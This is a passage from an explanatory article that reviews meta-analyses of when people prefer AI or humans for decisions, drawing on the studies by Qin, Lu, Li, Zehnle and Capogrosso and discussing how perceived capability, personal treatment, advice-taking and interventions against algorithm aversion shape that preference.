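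The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for a personal approach. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. AI seemed capable of forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting, and neither task seemed to need a personal approach. AI also seemed capable of diagnosing skin cancer and recommending movies, but those tasks seemed personal. Running an experiment with human participants seemed fairly impersonal, but AI's ability to do it was unproven.

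The supplement gives the average effect for each combination in three versions of the analysis. One leaves out eight extreme results, another splits the decisions at the median ratings, and the third drops studies of below-median quality.

| AI seems more capable | Task seems personal | Without extreme results | Divided at the medians | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
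| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

These tables cover at most 414 effect sizes, but the pattern is the same in all three versions. In impersonal tasks, people were far more favorable to AI when it seemed more capable than humans, by 0.74 to 0.90. In personal tasks, its apparent capability made almost no difference, though this finding is less secure because only 12 to 23 groups of participants judged personal tasks at which AI seemed better.

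Results also varied a lot within each combination. For impersonal tasks at which AI seemed better, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of effects lie between −0.14 and 0.67, so people may not prefer the machine even when both conditions are met.

Thirteen coders also rated how emotional and how analytical each kind of decision was, to check whether the need for personal treatment only reflected how emotional a task was. Neither rating, alone or combined with capability or personal treatment, identified tasks in which people reliably preferred AI. Where AI seemed more capable, the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither was reliably different from zero. So a task can involve emotions without turning people away from a capable machine.

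### Other influences on the preference

Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a physical form, but Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the most negative responses. The results may differ because of the kinds of robots studied, since a machine that serves food in a restaurant raises different worries from one that drives a car.

It is also unclear whether people resist machines more when they have to act than when they only give an opinion. Qin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found people less favorable to AI in studies that measured behavior than in studies that measured attitudes, but Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrank as studies became more realistic. Qin and colleagues also found people more favorable to AI when each participant saw only the human or only the machine, but in Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, people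 accepted the better machine mainly when they saw both.

Appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Lu suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence for this, because countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways.

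Li and colleagues found that people were less accepting of AI in tasks that involved moral judgment (by 0.20) or sensitive personal data (by 0.23). Acceptance did not reliably differ when the result also affected people other than the user.

### Rating advice and having to act on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that distinguishes decision-makers, who must choose whether to accept a recommendation, from bystanders, who only judge what a human or an AI has produced. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to follow it. The summary describes the decision-makers' preference as strong, while the abstract describes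 it as a general trend, so its size is uncertain.

A wish for self-determination does not easily explain this preference, because the adviser, human or machine, only recommends and the person still decides. Doubt about results is a better explanation, because a bad health plan harms someone who follows it but not a bystander. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. In the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was someone else. The association also mentions the empathy and trust that people see in a human adviser, which may matter apart from the quality of the advice.

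*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of advice in general, pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets on weight of advice, the measure that Logg and colleagues used. It also points to quality, since the only factor that independently predicted weight of advice was information suggesting how good the advice was.

In the moral decisions discussed earlier, the pattern seemed to be reversed, with onlookers more opposed to machines than people who had a donation to allocate. But those onlookers were judging who should have authority over a decision, while the bystanders in the meta-analysis were judging advice or other content. The people with a donation could also hand over the decision itself, whereas people who get advice still make the decision themselves.

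### What reduces aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. Across 89 effect sizes, the interventions reduced it by an average of 0.23 on Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. The researchers divided the interventions into those that focused on the person, the algorithm or the context in which the two interact. Changing the context worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, so the other two kinds must have had much smaller effects.

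Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two approaches in particular: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task as more objective. Neither makes the algorithm more accurate or gives the person more control. Someone who thinks only a human should decide has no reason to care how many others found the algorithm useful. So if these approaches work, many people's resistance probably comes from uncertainty about how good the machine is.

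These interventions could also work by persuading people who had good reasons for doubt. People might trust an algorithm more after being told that its task is objective or that many others use it, even if the task is subjective or the algorithm performs poorly. A smaller aversion is therefore not evidence that the original aversion was a mistake. We also can't conclude that interventions would remove the small overall preference for humans by comparing it with the average of 0.23, because the two averages come from different studies and researchers probably test interventions where they expect resistance.

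### Why these averages can miss a wish to decide

The effect size compares a machine with a human, so a reluctance to delegate to both may not show up in it. For example, if one group rates its willingness to let a human invest its savings, another rates its willingness to let a machine do so, and both average 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the effect size is zero even though both groups are reluctant.

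| | Machine | Human adviser | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't mind delegating | 4.7 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| People who want to decide for themselves | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

In this invented example, the second group is much less willing to give up the decision, but the effect size is the same. A meta-analysis would treat the two groups as equally averse to machines.

Participants' wish to decide for themselves affects d only when the human alternative is the participant, as in most of the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. In those experiments, its effect is mixed with the effects of overconfidence and any dislike of machines. Li and colleagues included studies that compare AI with human agents. Neither their list of coded features nor the one in the supplement to the review by Qin and colleagues includes whether the human was the participant or someone else, or how much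 participants wanted control.

Li and colleagues coded two features related to control. Acceptance of AI was 0.34 lower when it acted with little or no human intervention than when it only gave advice. But close user involvement in the process, such as supplying information or adjusting how the system worked, made no reliable difference.

A wish to keep the final say for its own sake would not explain the first result, because people with that wish should also have resisted a human who acted for them, and the gap between machine and human would not have grown. The wider gap suggests that people doubt a machine more when nobody can check what it does, or that they dislike giving machines authority. This reasoning assumes that the human in each study had the same role as the machine.

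The finding that involvement had no effect seems to conflict with the forecasting experiments, in which being able to make tiny adjustments won many people over. But Li and colleagues use a broader category of involvement, which includes typing in data, a task that gives a person no power over the result.

### How much the two conditions explain

In impersonal tasks, Qin and colleagues' findings fit the performance explanation well, because people preferred the machine where it seemed better and the human where it did not. But coders rated capability for each kind of task, so the ratings don't show how accurate the machines were or what participants in a particular study believed about them.

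Most of the pooled evidence also comes from studies that did not present the machine as better. Li and colleagues classified only 21 of their 287 effect sizes as cases in which people saw AI as more capable than humans. In the other 266, people saw it as no better or the study did not specify. The average of −0.15 therefore mostly reflects a preference for humans over machines that participants had no reason to think were better, which is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

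Seeing AI as more capable raised acceptance by 0.26, or by 0.48 after the researchers accounted for the other features they coded. Both figures are larger than the average preference for humans, so people probably slightly preferred the machine, on average, when they thought it was better. Acceptance was also 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra rewards, such as for accurate answers. The performance explanation predicts both results.

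Results for personal tasks are harder to interpret. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI identifies skin cancer more accurately. Yet in one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people leaned toward the better AI for this same task. A single rating for each kind of decision can't account for what each experiment told its participants about accuracy.

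As in the medical experiments, people may want personal treatment because they expect it to be more accurate or because they want individual attention. Lu favors something like the second explanation and attributes to people "a fundamental desire to see themselves as unique". Neither reason is a desire to decide for oneself, since a patient whose doctor listens carefully may still leave the decision to the doctor.

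Sun Yat-sen University's *For the first time, the mystery of AI aversion or appreciation* suggests that aversion may come from "subjective psychological biases" rather than from deficiencies in AI, but the review does not establish this. Preferring a human because the AI seems less capable is reasonable, and wanting individual attention is not a bias.

Changes over time support the view that aversion depends on how well machines perform. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, particularly in judgments of performance and competence. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. A principled objection to machine authority should not weaken just because machines improve, though growing familiarity with AI could also explain the change.

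Lu does not claim that only capability and personal treatment matter, and some evidence fits neither. The account does not explain the Zurich experiment, where people paid to keep a decision from another person. It also fits poorly with the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth Global Dialogue, which asked participants to assume an AI was more accurate than humans. Setting rules for everyone requires little attention to any one person, so this AI should meet both conditions, yet about two-thirds of participants would never let it set those rules.
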